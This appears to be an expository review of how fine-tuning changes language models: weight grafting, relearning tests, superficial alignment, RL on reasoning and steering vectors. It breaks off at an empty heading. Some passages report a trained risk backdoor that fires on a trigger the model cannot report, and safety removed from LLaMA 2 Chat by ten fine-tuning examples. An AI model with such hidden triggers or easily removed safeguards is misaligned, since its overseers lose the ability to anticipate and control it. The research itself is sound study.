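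A set of changes is sufficient if adding it to the base model produces the new answer, and necessary if the answer disappears when every change except that set is added. The two positions together are sufficient, and the model needs at least one of them. If enrichment and recall are each enough to produce the answer in a model, undoing either one leaves the answer intact. A researcher who undid only one would wrongly conclude that it played no part.

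The last row is harder to explain. Gemma sometimes ranked the right co-star in its top five with fine-tuned weights only at the name, but almost never did with them at every position except the last. In a related test where the prompt also contained the film's title, adding fine-tuned weights at the title to those at the name improved GPT-2 XL, made little difference to Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse. Evidently, adding more of the fine-tuned weights doesn't always bring a model closer to the fine-tuned one. For GPT-2 XL, Nief and colleagues suggest that computation at the words between the name and the last token can extract the co-star from the name and pass it on.

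They also tested whether the results depended on the word "with". In the prompt "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Robson Green? A: An actor named", the last token is "named", which has nothing to do with co-starring. The results were similar, so the position just before the answer matters more than the word in it. The pattern was also much the same for invented actors and for shuffled casts, which contradicted the model's original training.

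### Separating the fact from the task

A graft can restore the right answer without carrying the fact. The fine-tuned models had also read many sentences of the same form as the test, so some of the grafted weights may only make the model more likely to name an actor at that point. To separate these possibilities, Nief and colleagues relied on the fact that language models generally fail to reverse a relation they have learned in one direction (covered in a later section).

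The task model was trained only on texts in which Paige Turco's name comes before Robson Green's. It learned what kind of answer to give to a prompt that starts with Robson Green, but not which actor to name. The relation model was trained on both orders, so it can name the actor. Both models had the same training on the form of the text, and they differ mainly in whether they learned the fact in the tested direction.

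The researchers then grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the feed-forward layers and the attention output matrices, which write the heads' results into the residual stream, worked nearly as well as grafting all of the attention and feed-forward weights. Grafting just these parts in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. With the feed-forward layers alone, top-5 accuracy was 29% lower in Gemma and 41% lower in Llama, which surprised the researchers.

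A second experiment copied weights from two other models into the base model. The task model supplied the attention weights at the name and at the last token, and the relation model supplied the output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token in the later half of the network. This hybrid recovered a large part of the performance. Most of the attention changes in the recall route therefore seem to be shared by every fact of the same form, while the output matrices and late feed-forward layers hold what is specific to one pair of actors.

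Two cautions apply to this split. The task model had read both names together, but in the other order. Both models would therefore contain any part of the fact that doesn't depend on order, and the comparison could not detect it. Recall at the last token was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and the researchers did not break down the enrichment route into components in the same way.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that disabling attention harmed recall more than disabling the feed-forward layers. Grafting replaces a component with its earlier version instead of removing it, so it identifies what fine-tuning added to the model, which may be only a small part of what the model uses to answer. Replacing a component that is essential for recall but didn't change during fine-tuning would make no difference.

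### Does this conflict with attention-only training?

An attention matrix matters a great deal in the grafting experiments, but the grafts that recovered the film facts also included the feed-forward layers, so they don't show that attention can store a new fact by itself. They are therefore consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that their Qwen2.5 model learned few new facts when only its attention was trainable.

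Kaplan and colleagues measured what a model can learn when part of it is frozen, while Nief and colleagues measured what a finished model depends on after all its parts have changed together. Suppose a feed-forward neuron becomes active when the running vector's match with its key exceeds 1, and the match for some actor starts at 0.4. Unrestricted training raises the match by 0.5 through the neuron's key and by 0.3 through the attention output matrix, to 1.2. Grafting only the feed-forward change gives 0.9, and grafting only the attention change gives 0.7, so neither activates the neuron. If attention had been frozen, training could have kept changing the key until the match reached 1.2.

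A part can therefore be necessary in one fine-tuned model even though another model could learn the same fact without changing that part. In both experiments, though, feed-forward layers carry much of the new fact, and attention can learn the form of the answer.

### Twenty real film articles

Templated texts put names in predictable places, which could make position-based grafts give cleaner results than they would on ordinary prose. Nief and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rephrasings of each article. Grafting at the first actor's name and the last token again nearly matched the fine-tuned model, while grafting everywhere else did no better than the base model. Each route alone worked less well than it had with the templates, so they also reported how often the right name was among the top 50 tokens.

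Twenty films are a small sample, and the write-up lists other problems. The results may depend on sentence structure or on the order in which the articles mention the actors. Gemma's original training data may also have included pre-release coverage of some of the films, in which case fine-tuning would have strengthened old knowledge instead of adding new facts.

### What a graft can miss

Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure. Nief and colleagues printed five randomly chosen outputs from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last token. The right name was among the top five in four of them but ranked first in only one. In one of the others, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right name, "Uta", less than 1%, so a person reading its answer would conclude that it hadn't learned the fact.

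Mixing weights can also disrupt a model's predictions. In one example, with fine-tuned weights used only at the actor's name, Gemma gave "a" a probability of 36.5%, "an" 15.1%, "the" 9.1% and the right name 1.6%. The researchers suspect that when only some positions carry the new information, the model's predictions become less certain and shift toward common words. It wasn't clear beforehand that grafting would work at all, since the two models could have become too different for their parts to work together.

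A failed graft is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because the weights may contain the fact but not work with the other model's activations. The claim that the two positions are necessary has this weakness, since it relies on a failed graft. In that test, however, GPT-2 XL's sample outputs still favoured sensible words such as "her", "his" and common first names, so the mixture had not broken the model in any obvious way.

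How strongly each route works also depends on the training. When Nief and colleagues trained Gemma at a tenth of the learning rate and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews, the overall pattern stayed the same, but each route alone had a weaker effect. One position may therefore be sufficient only in a model trained hard on a narrow set of texts.

Larger models may have more than two routes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg) used repeated activation patching to find the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to compute a property of an entity. For the same fact, it found several sets that worked equally well, often with gaps between the layers. The paper did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, but if fine-tuned facts can also be retrieved through several sets of layers,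 removing the changes from one group of layers would rarely remove the fact.

All the film questions also take a single step, from one actor to another. For Dunmarrow, a graft might identify the weights that supply the city's elevation. Predicting that a power cut would flood the streets also requires the model to connect the elevation with the pumps, and those weights may not be enough. Testing each graft on both questions would show whether the answers depend on the same weight changes.

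### Later uses of grafting

*Weight Patching* (2026) moves weights from a specialised model into its base model at the level of single attention heads and neurons. Its main application is instruction following. The input stays the same, and the test is whether the transplanted weights recover an internal state linked to the behaviour. Testing every neuron exactly would take too long, so the method first estimates the effects with gradients. In general, for a component $c$ whose weights changed by $\Delta_c$, such an estimate of the change in a score $S$ is

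$$S(\theta + \Delta_c) - S(\theta) \approx \nabla_{\theta_c} S \cdot \Delta_c$$

One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every component. These estimates become unreliable when the change is large or when two components have an effect only together, as in the neuron example above.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped larger groups of weights, whole blocks of layers, between base and fine-tuned models. It found that fine-tuning changed the late layers of OLMo 2 models most, and inferred that those layers preferentially encode the knowledge for the new task. But the swaps changed test scores only marginally, so they do little to support that inference, and Panigrahi and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt it.

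*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) also found a mismatch between size and function. Changes in the models' internal organisation at each layer, measured using gradients, did not follow the size of the weight changes. Its grafts moved spans of layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones to see whether the instruction-tuned models would reason better without more training, so they tested general ability rather than single facts.

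The word "grafting" has since acquired another meaning. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), it means training a LoRA addition $\Delta$ on the base model with invented documents and then adding it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{inst}} + \Delta$$

This transfers the whole update from one version of a model to another. Success would show that the update still works in the second version, but not which of the updated weights carry a particular belief.

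## Whether fine-tuning adds an ability or redirects an old one

Grafting can show which changed weights an answer depends on, but not whether those weights contain anything new. A small change that switched on an ability the base model already had would pass the same tests. Panigrahi and colleagues recovered nearly all of a skill by grafting a few thousand weights, and so few weights seem more likely to redirect an old ability than to contain a whole new one. Several research groups have concluded that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities. They have good evidence for some abilities, but the claim fails for new facts.

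### A counting task with a shortcut

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used tasks so simple that they knew what the model could do before fine-tuning. They trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b, at a learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than in the original training.

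In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, depending on the run, b occurred exactly once more than a. On those strings, a model could use a shortcut, counting a and adding one instead of counting b. Both methods give the right answer, three, for "abcbacb", but for "bbbac" the shortcut gives two instead of three.

Models that had rarely counted b in their original training took the shortcut, and did well only on test strings where it worked. If $f$ is the old ability to count a, such a model computes

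$$g(f(x))$$

where $g$ adds one. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small change on top of an old ability. Models with more practice at b learned to count it properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

The researchers checked whether the models could still count a's by searching for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and made the models worse at the new task. The search used examples of the old task, but choosing 15 neurons to delete is unlikely to teach a model to count. Probes on the running vector also recovered the number of a's, mostly about as well as before fine-tuning. They did worse when the model had taken the shortcut and been fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

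In another test, Jain and colleagues used a compiler to write a program for counting a's directly into a transformer's weights, which made its attention easy to interpret. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate to count b's, the model still attended to a's. Its attention changed only when they used a higher learning rate and removed the shortcut from the data. The wrapper result therefore applies to fine-tuning that changes the weights only slightly, which is common but not universal.

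### Relearning speed as a test

If an old ability is still there under a wrapper, a little training should bring it back. Jain and colleagues took models that had spent 10,000 steps learning to count b and trained them to count a again. Any model can eventually learn to count a, so the test needs a control that never had the ability. Their control had learned to count b from the start.

Models that had practised b in their original training could count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. The control needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The shortcut models, which are the main examples of wrappers, therefore had a much smaller advantage over the control than the first group did.

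The researchers repeated the test on language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned six models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again and compared them with a control that had never been trained on a story with a twist. Before relearning, four of the six still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, which gave them a head start that had nothing to do with hidden ability. The other two are a fairer comparison, because they and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories.

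| Stories with a twist | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matched model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second matched model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The matched models relearned faster, although the control caught up by the end. Almost all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference after 30 steps could be two to four stories.

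Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, matched the starting points in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained a model towards some behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews. They then trained it in the opposite direction until its score was close to where it had started, and repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour in the third, even though it behaved about the same at the start of that stage.

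They explain how two models can behave alike but learn at different speeds. Let $S$ be the probability that a model refuses a harmful request. Let $p^+$ be the probabilities of its first token in the cases where it goes on to refuse, and $p^-$ the same probabilities where it does not. If training changes the scores of the first token by a small amount $\Delta z$, the probability of refusing changes by about

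$$S(1-S)\,(p^+ - p^-)\cdot\Delta z$$

Suppose two models each refuse 10% of the time. In the first, 90% of refusals and 10% of other answers begin with "I". In the second, only 30% of refusals do, and still 10% of other answers. Raising the score of "I" by the same small amount increases refusals four times as much in the first model, because $0.9 - 0.1$ is four times $0.3 - 0.1$. Earlier training could leave a pattern like the first model's in place after $S$ has returned to its old value.

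Huang and colleagues could not measure these quantities directly in large models, so their experiments fit this explanation but do not confirm it. Models with a longer first stage also received more training overall. A control with an equally long first stage on unrelated text would show how much the extra training contributes. Fast relearning is evidence that some trace of earlier training survives, but it may be much less than the full ability.

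### Forgetting that retraining reverses

A stricter relearning test for facts is to retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on others. If the facts are arbitrary, retraining can restore the habit of answering but can't teach the facts that were left out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran this test with facts about invented people.

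1. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, covering six details such as birthday and employer.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people.
3. They fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 people it had never read about.
4. At many points in the third step, they copied the model, gave the copy one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half.

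Accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of the third stage. The retrained copies still scored nearly 100% at that point, and 96% at the end. So the model still stored nearly all the old facts but had mostly lost the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

Researchers could run the same test on the Qwen model that Kaplan and colleagues trained on known and unknown facts. It would show how much of the drop in held-out accuracy came from failing to retrieve facts that were still in the weights.

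To find out what happened in the first 150 steps, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which the weights moved at different stages of training. In those steps, the weights moved along nearly the same directions as in the second stage, when the model had learned to answer questions. The comparison doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement, but the loss on the old questions rose sharply at the same time, which suggests that training was undoing the earlier change. Later changes were along different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

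Freezing the lowest layers and the input embeddings reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it. After learning about the new people, the model answered 11% of the old questions without freezing and 44% with seven layers frozen. It answered 77% when the new training included a fifth of the old data.

Freezing helped less when the new data contained new knowledge. In one test, the researchers taught LLaMA 3 8B Instruct ten sets of factual edits, one after another. Freezing only the lowest layer after the first set raised the average score from 62% to 71%, while freezing three layers from the start of training lowered it to 54%. Learning new answers may require changing the same layers that preserve old ones.

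In their most striking example, fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B Chat on ten examples that presented the model as an obedient assistant reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The recovery is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, because there was no comparison with the base version of LLaMA 2, which might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

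### How much of alignment is superficial?

After a model's original training, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a step researchers often call alignment. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from the original training and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. Their model, LIMA, followed instructions well after being fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

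A small training set doesn't show how much of the result is format. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by training only the output embeddings of LLaMA 2 to match the next-token probabilities of LLaMA 2 Chat, the aligned version, as closely as possible. Everything up to the final running vector stayed the same, so the new model could differ from the base model only in how it turned that vector into words.

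| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful, informative answers | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Same, with new output embeddings | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| Same, with new output embeddings | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output embeddings reproduced all of the safety gain, but on average only 58% of the maths gain and 78% of the truthfulness gain, so by this measure alignment is not wholly superficial. Safety training can change mainly the first few tokens of an answer, and Chen and colleagues found the largest differences from the base model in roughly the first ten tokens.

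In one of their examples, the base model was asked for the total cost of some pastries and just added up the prices per dozen. With the new output embeddings, it correctly multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The aligned model gave the right total, 694.

The missing part of the gain may come from an ability the base model already had. The base model may have been able to add these numbers under some other prompt, and alignment could have redirected that ability by changing the middle layers. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) likewise see no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in the output layer. They instead propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model.

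For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length of } P : P \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T \text{ when given } \theta\}$$

where $P$ is a computer program. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would need a very long program on their own need only a short one when the program can use a pre-trained model.

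No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. A program might contain a prompt, some training examples or the weights of a LoRA adapter. They used the model to compress the prompts and training examples, since a text with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. The program decompresses the text and then either adds it to the prompt or trains on it.

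OLMo 3 32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes). Without help, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. It's hard to see how 545 bytes could teach a model arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that the base model already had most of the ability.

A short program is weaker evidence that the model already stored a single fact. A compressed sentence giving Dunmarrow's elevation would take perhaps a hundred bits, even though the fact would be new to the model. Program length becomes useful when there are many facts. One short program that teaches the question format could let the model answer questions about any number of facts it already stores, but a program that has to supply the facts must grow with their number, as a fact-storing layer must.

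### What redirection leaves out

Fine-tuning most clearly adds something when it teaches a model facts it didn't know. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their Qwen model, it learned the question format well but almost none of the unknown facts. If the model had only needed a cue to produce the answers, it should have done better.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many tasks kept improving with fine-tuning beyond a few examples, which would be surprising if fine-tuning only selected a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition allows for this, because a high score may need a long program even if a moderate score does not. This makes the hypothesis more precise but also easier to defend, because slow improvement at high scores does not contradict a claim about moderate ones.

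Their own results show how much the chosen score matters. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%, which is as long as the program that stores a complete new set of weights. The version its developers had post-trained (trained further after the original training) could reach 82.8%. Part of the improvement may come from practice on the same kind of question, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

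The synthetic experiments are also limited, because Jain and colleagues gave their models a relevant ability before fine-tuning and then looked for signs that it had survived. This can show that a wrapper is possible, but not how often a model has nothing suitable to wrap. Even in their experiments, some models could not count b well at first and learned to do so during fine-tuning. With a large language model, researchers often don't know whether the original training covered a skill, so they can't set up the same comparison.

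### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) treats whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities as an open question. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the successful attempts become more probable. This might seem more likely to create abilities than training on example answers, because the model doesn't simply copy them. But the paper cites earlier work that found base models already check their steps and go back to correct them, and other work suggesting that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

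A common test is to give the base model several attempts at a problem that only the trained model seems able to solve. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$, this is 96%, although the model would usually fail on its first attempt.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has the clearest numerical evidence for redirection. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. The base model could therefore already produce these answers, and training made it do so more reliably. However, the sample is small, and a model can reach the right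 number by faulty reasoning.

A more direct test is to change only how the answer begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens could bring a base model's performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 carry at most about 34 bits, far too few to describe a method of reasoning. The base model must therefore already have been able to use the method, at least on the problems where this worked.

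The strongest argument that fine-tuning can add an ability concerns problems that need many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already do, and so builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the chain in about one attempt in a thousand, so 64 attempts would find a solution only 6% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the chain in 35% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem.

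Whether the trained model has a new ability then depends on how many attempts the base model should get. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, because it only rewards answers the model already produces. But softmax gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, any model can produce any answer. The claim is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, and everyone making the comparison has to use the same limit.

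*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a significant one by the end, and interprets them as newly built. They could also be old features that the early models would have used under a different prompt. One could test this by giving those early models the two-token cues and checking whether the features become active.

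Differences in training length may explain some of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short runs mostly taught formatting, but that training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking was lenient about format. The paper interprets this as a modest real improvement in reasoning. More reliable use of an old ability would also raise accuracy, so telling the two apart would require running the many-attempts test on the newly solved problems as well. The evidence favours redirection for short runs on school maths, but for long runs and long chains of reasoning, the answer depends heavily on what counts as already having an ability.

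### Learning that ordinary prompts miss

The opposite mistake is to conclude from unchanged answers that a model has learned nothing. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, showed this with a small diffusion model, a network that generates images. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, each paired with a few numbers describing its colour and size. They then asked it for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

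With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried two stronger methods: adding the direction for blue to the model's internal activations, and using a description with an exaggerated amount of blue. Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

Before that point, the same interventions failed. This matters because a strong enough intervention could produce a blue circle by itself, even in a model that had not learned to combine colour and size. Since the interventions worked only after a certain amount of training, the model must have learned something by then that it did not yet use in response to ordinary prompts.

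To find out what earlier versions of the model still lacked, the researchers gave them the part of the finished model that processes the prompt. With this part, the earlier versions could draw small blue circles from about the stage of training when the interventions began to work. The later training had therefore mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

The same happened with photographs of faces. The training data contained no women wearing hats, and even after 2 million training steps the model did not generate them from an ordinary prompt, but interventions on its activations produced them. These image models handle only a few simple concepts, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the effect is general. However, Zheng and colleagues found something similar in a language model, which still stored facts that it no longer gave in its answers.

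A model fine-tuned on the Dunmarrow documents may have stored their facts even if it still answers questions about the city as the base model would. One way to check is to train both models briefly on questions about half of the facts and test them on the rest. This training can teach the base model the question format but not the remaining facts. If the fine-tuned model does clearly better on those, it had learned more from the documents than its first answers showed.

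## When fine-tuning adds one constant direction

In several experiments, fine-tuning added nearly the same vector to a model's activations whatever the text was about, and this was enough for the model to correctly answer questions far from its training texts. Such a vector can push a model towards a concept it already had, so broad generalisation is weaker evidence of a new concept than it seems.

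### Conclusions that the training data only implied

In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model acts on a conclusion that its training data implied but never stated, with none of that data in the prompt. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and real cities. If the codename stood for Tokyo, the training examples would not include that fact, but only Tokyo would fit all the distances. They then tested whether the model could name the city and answer other questions about it.

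*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies this task and three others in Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | What the model learns to do in training | Out-of-context test |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Give distances and directions from a codenamed city | Name the city and answer questions about it |
| Functions | Give the output of a codenamed function, such as 3x + 2 | Describe the function in words or code |
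| Risky or safe choices | Always pick the risky option, or always the safe one | Describe its own attitude to risk |
| Risk backdoor | Pick the risky option only if the prompt contains a trigger | Report that it has such a trigger |

The questions pose everyday choices, such as whether to post a meme that is sure to get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none. The dataset has 288 questions, according to *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up of the project. After training on 80% of them, the model chose as intended on about 97% of the rest.

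Wang and colleagues trained LoRA additions only in the feed-forward layers, either in every layer or in just one. With additions in every layer, the model learned almost nothing that helped on the out-of-context tests for cities and functions. Training a single layer worked better, probably because it reduced overfitting. The best layer was 22 for the risky and safe choices, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. Their explanation therefore applies mainly to a restricted kind of training, and it's unclear how well it applies to ordinary runs that change many layers.

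### The vector inside the LoRA addition

For an input $x$, a LoRA addition $\Delta W$ adds the vector $\Delta W x$ to a layer's output, which could differ for every token. To test whether it did, Wang and colleagues took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then computed the absolute cosine between every pair of the 40 added vectors. In three of the four tasks, nearly all the values were close to 1 (they left out the backdoor). The added vectors therefore lay along roughly one direction, even for tokens from the Trafalgar passage.

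They then extracted this direction, fixed its length, and added it to the base model in place of the LoRA addition. On the functions task, this restored part of the ability, but less reliably than LoRA did.

The researchers froze all the model's weights and trained a vector from scratch, which matched or beat LoRA on every task except the backdoor. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer for the risky and safe choices, and only at the codename for cities and functions. In the city and function tasks, they had therefore specified by hand that the vector should apply only when the codename appeared, which is close to training the embedding of a new word.

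Some of the directions had a readable meaning. The output embeddings most similar to the extracted "safe" direction included those of "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The direction for Tokyo, however, matched only unrelated word fragments. Five training runs on the same function gave vectors with low similarity to each other. The trained "safe" vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the extracted one, and *Interim Research Report* suggests that many directions may steer towards safety equally well.

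### How a constant vector can produce a condition

Always adding the same vector at the last token gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the backdoor training task. This happened even though the task seems to need more than a constant vector, because the model has to choose differently depending on whether the trigger is present.

Attention offers a possible explanation. If a head's query is $Qh$, where $h$ is the running vector, adding $v$ to $h$ changes the head's score for a position with key $k_j$ to

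$$(Qh)\cdot k_j + (Qv)\cdot k_j$$

If $Qv$ matches only the trigger's key, the vector has no effect on this head until the trigger appears. If the head divides its attention equally among ten tokens, one of which is the trigger, raising the trigger's score by 4 increases its share from 10% to 86%. The head then copies much more of the trigger's value vector to the last position. If that value happens to point towards risk, the model picks the risky option.

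Wang and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence for this. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer. However, the model was no better than the base model at reporting that it had a trigger, so it failed the out-of-context test. LoRA failed this test too. The backdoor result therefore shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that it can explain out-of-context reasoning about a condition.

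### Models that describe their own behaviour

The risky-choice model's description of its own attitude is an example of what researchers call behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested whether one vector could produce it in larger models and other settings. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic choices, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it tries to make the user say a secret word. They then asked each model about its own behaviour, such as whether it writes secure or insecure code. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

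| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the rank-1 LoRA's changes | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One constant vector recovered nearly everything that the rank-1 LoRA had achieved, though LoRA in all layers was still better at the word game. A rank-1 LoRA can write along only one direction, so we learn little just from finding that it has a main direction. The size of its addition can still vary with the input, and the useful result is that the behaviour survived when that size was held constant.

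Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models scored before fine-tuning. The vectors from the risk setting scored 0.18 to 0.22 on the code questions, and those from the code setting scored 0.10 or 0.11 on the risk questions. These low scores suggest that the successful vectors did more than make the models agreeable to any question about themselves, and that there is no single direction for self-awareness.

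The term "self-awareness" may overstate what happens in the risk task, because a push towards risk could make a model answer "risky" to almost any question that allows that answer. *Interim Research Report* tested this by removing "you" from the questions put to Gemma 3, so that they no longer asked about the model. The vector had a similar effect on both versions of the questions, in roughly the same layers.

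### Testing for a constant direction

To find out whether another fine-tuning run mostly added a constant direction, run the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts. At one layer and one kind of position, such as the last token of each prompt, subtract the base model's running vector from the fine-tuned model's. This gives a difference $d_i$ for each text. If $\bar d$ is their mean, its share of their squared length is

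$$\frac{\|\bar d\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}$$

Suppose the differences for three texts are $(3, 0.2)$, $(2.9, -0.1)$ and $(3.1, 0)$. Their mean is about $(3, 0.033)$. Its squared length is 9.001, which is 99.8% of their average squared length of 9.023. The differences $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ lie along one line, so they would pass a cosine test that ignores the sign, but their mean is only $(1, 0)$. Its squared length is 11% of their average squared length.

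A high share is only a description, so the next step is to add $\bar d$ to the base model and measure how much of the new behaviour returns:

$$\frac{S_{\text{base}+\bar d} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score on some test. The texts used to compute $\bar d$ should include some that are unrelated to Dunmarrow. If they are all about that city, the mean can contain whatever the model has learned about it, and adding the mean may bring back specific facts as well as a general tendency.

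Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran a large version of this test on 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained rank-8 LoRA additions for 17 tasks (mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification) and nine behaviours, such as answering in French. The mean accounted for 83% of the squared length on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. When they replaced all of LoRA's additions with their mean, one fixed vector for each adapted matrix, the models kept 85% of the improvement on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours.

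Their control is a warning about relying on the geometry alone. On the tasks, the trained models' differences had an average cosine of 0.91 with their own mean, but a LoRA addition with random weights reached 0.84. A likely reason is that the inputs to a matrix already have a large average $\mu$ in common. Any addition can be split into

$$\Delta W x = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(x-\mu)$$

and if $\mu$ is large, the constant first part dominates even when the addition has learned nothing. The cosines that Wang and colleagues measured need the same caution, since they don't report a random control. Their stronger evidence is that the vectors changed the models' answers.

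Removing the mean tests whether the improvement from fine-tuning depends on it. On the tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that 61% of the improvement remained when they subtracted the mean at every position, and 75% and 84% when they removed it in two other ways. Either the constant part or the rest of the addition was therefore enough on its own to produce most of the improvement. On the four behaviours that require a fixed style or language, only 33% remained without the mean.

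They also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch. Models with these vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy on the tasks, within 0.1 points of LoRA's average, compared with 62.0% for the base models. Some of this improvement may come from learning the answer format. On DBpedia, where the model sorts articles by topic, accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5%, and the base models probably lacked the expected labels more than the ability to recognise a topic.

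### Where the account runs out

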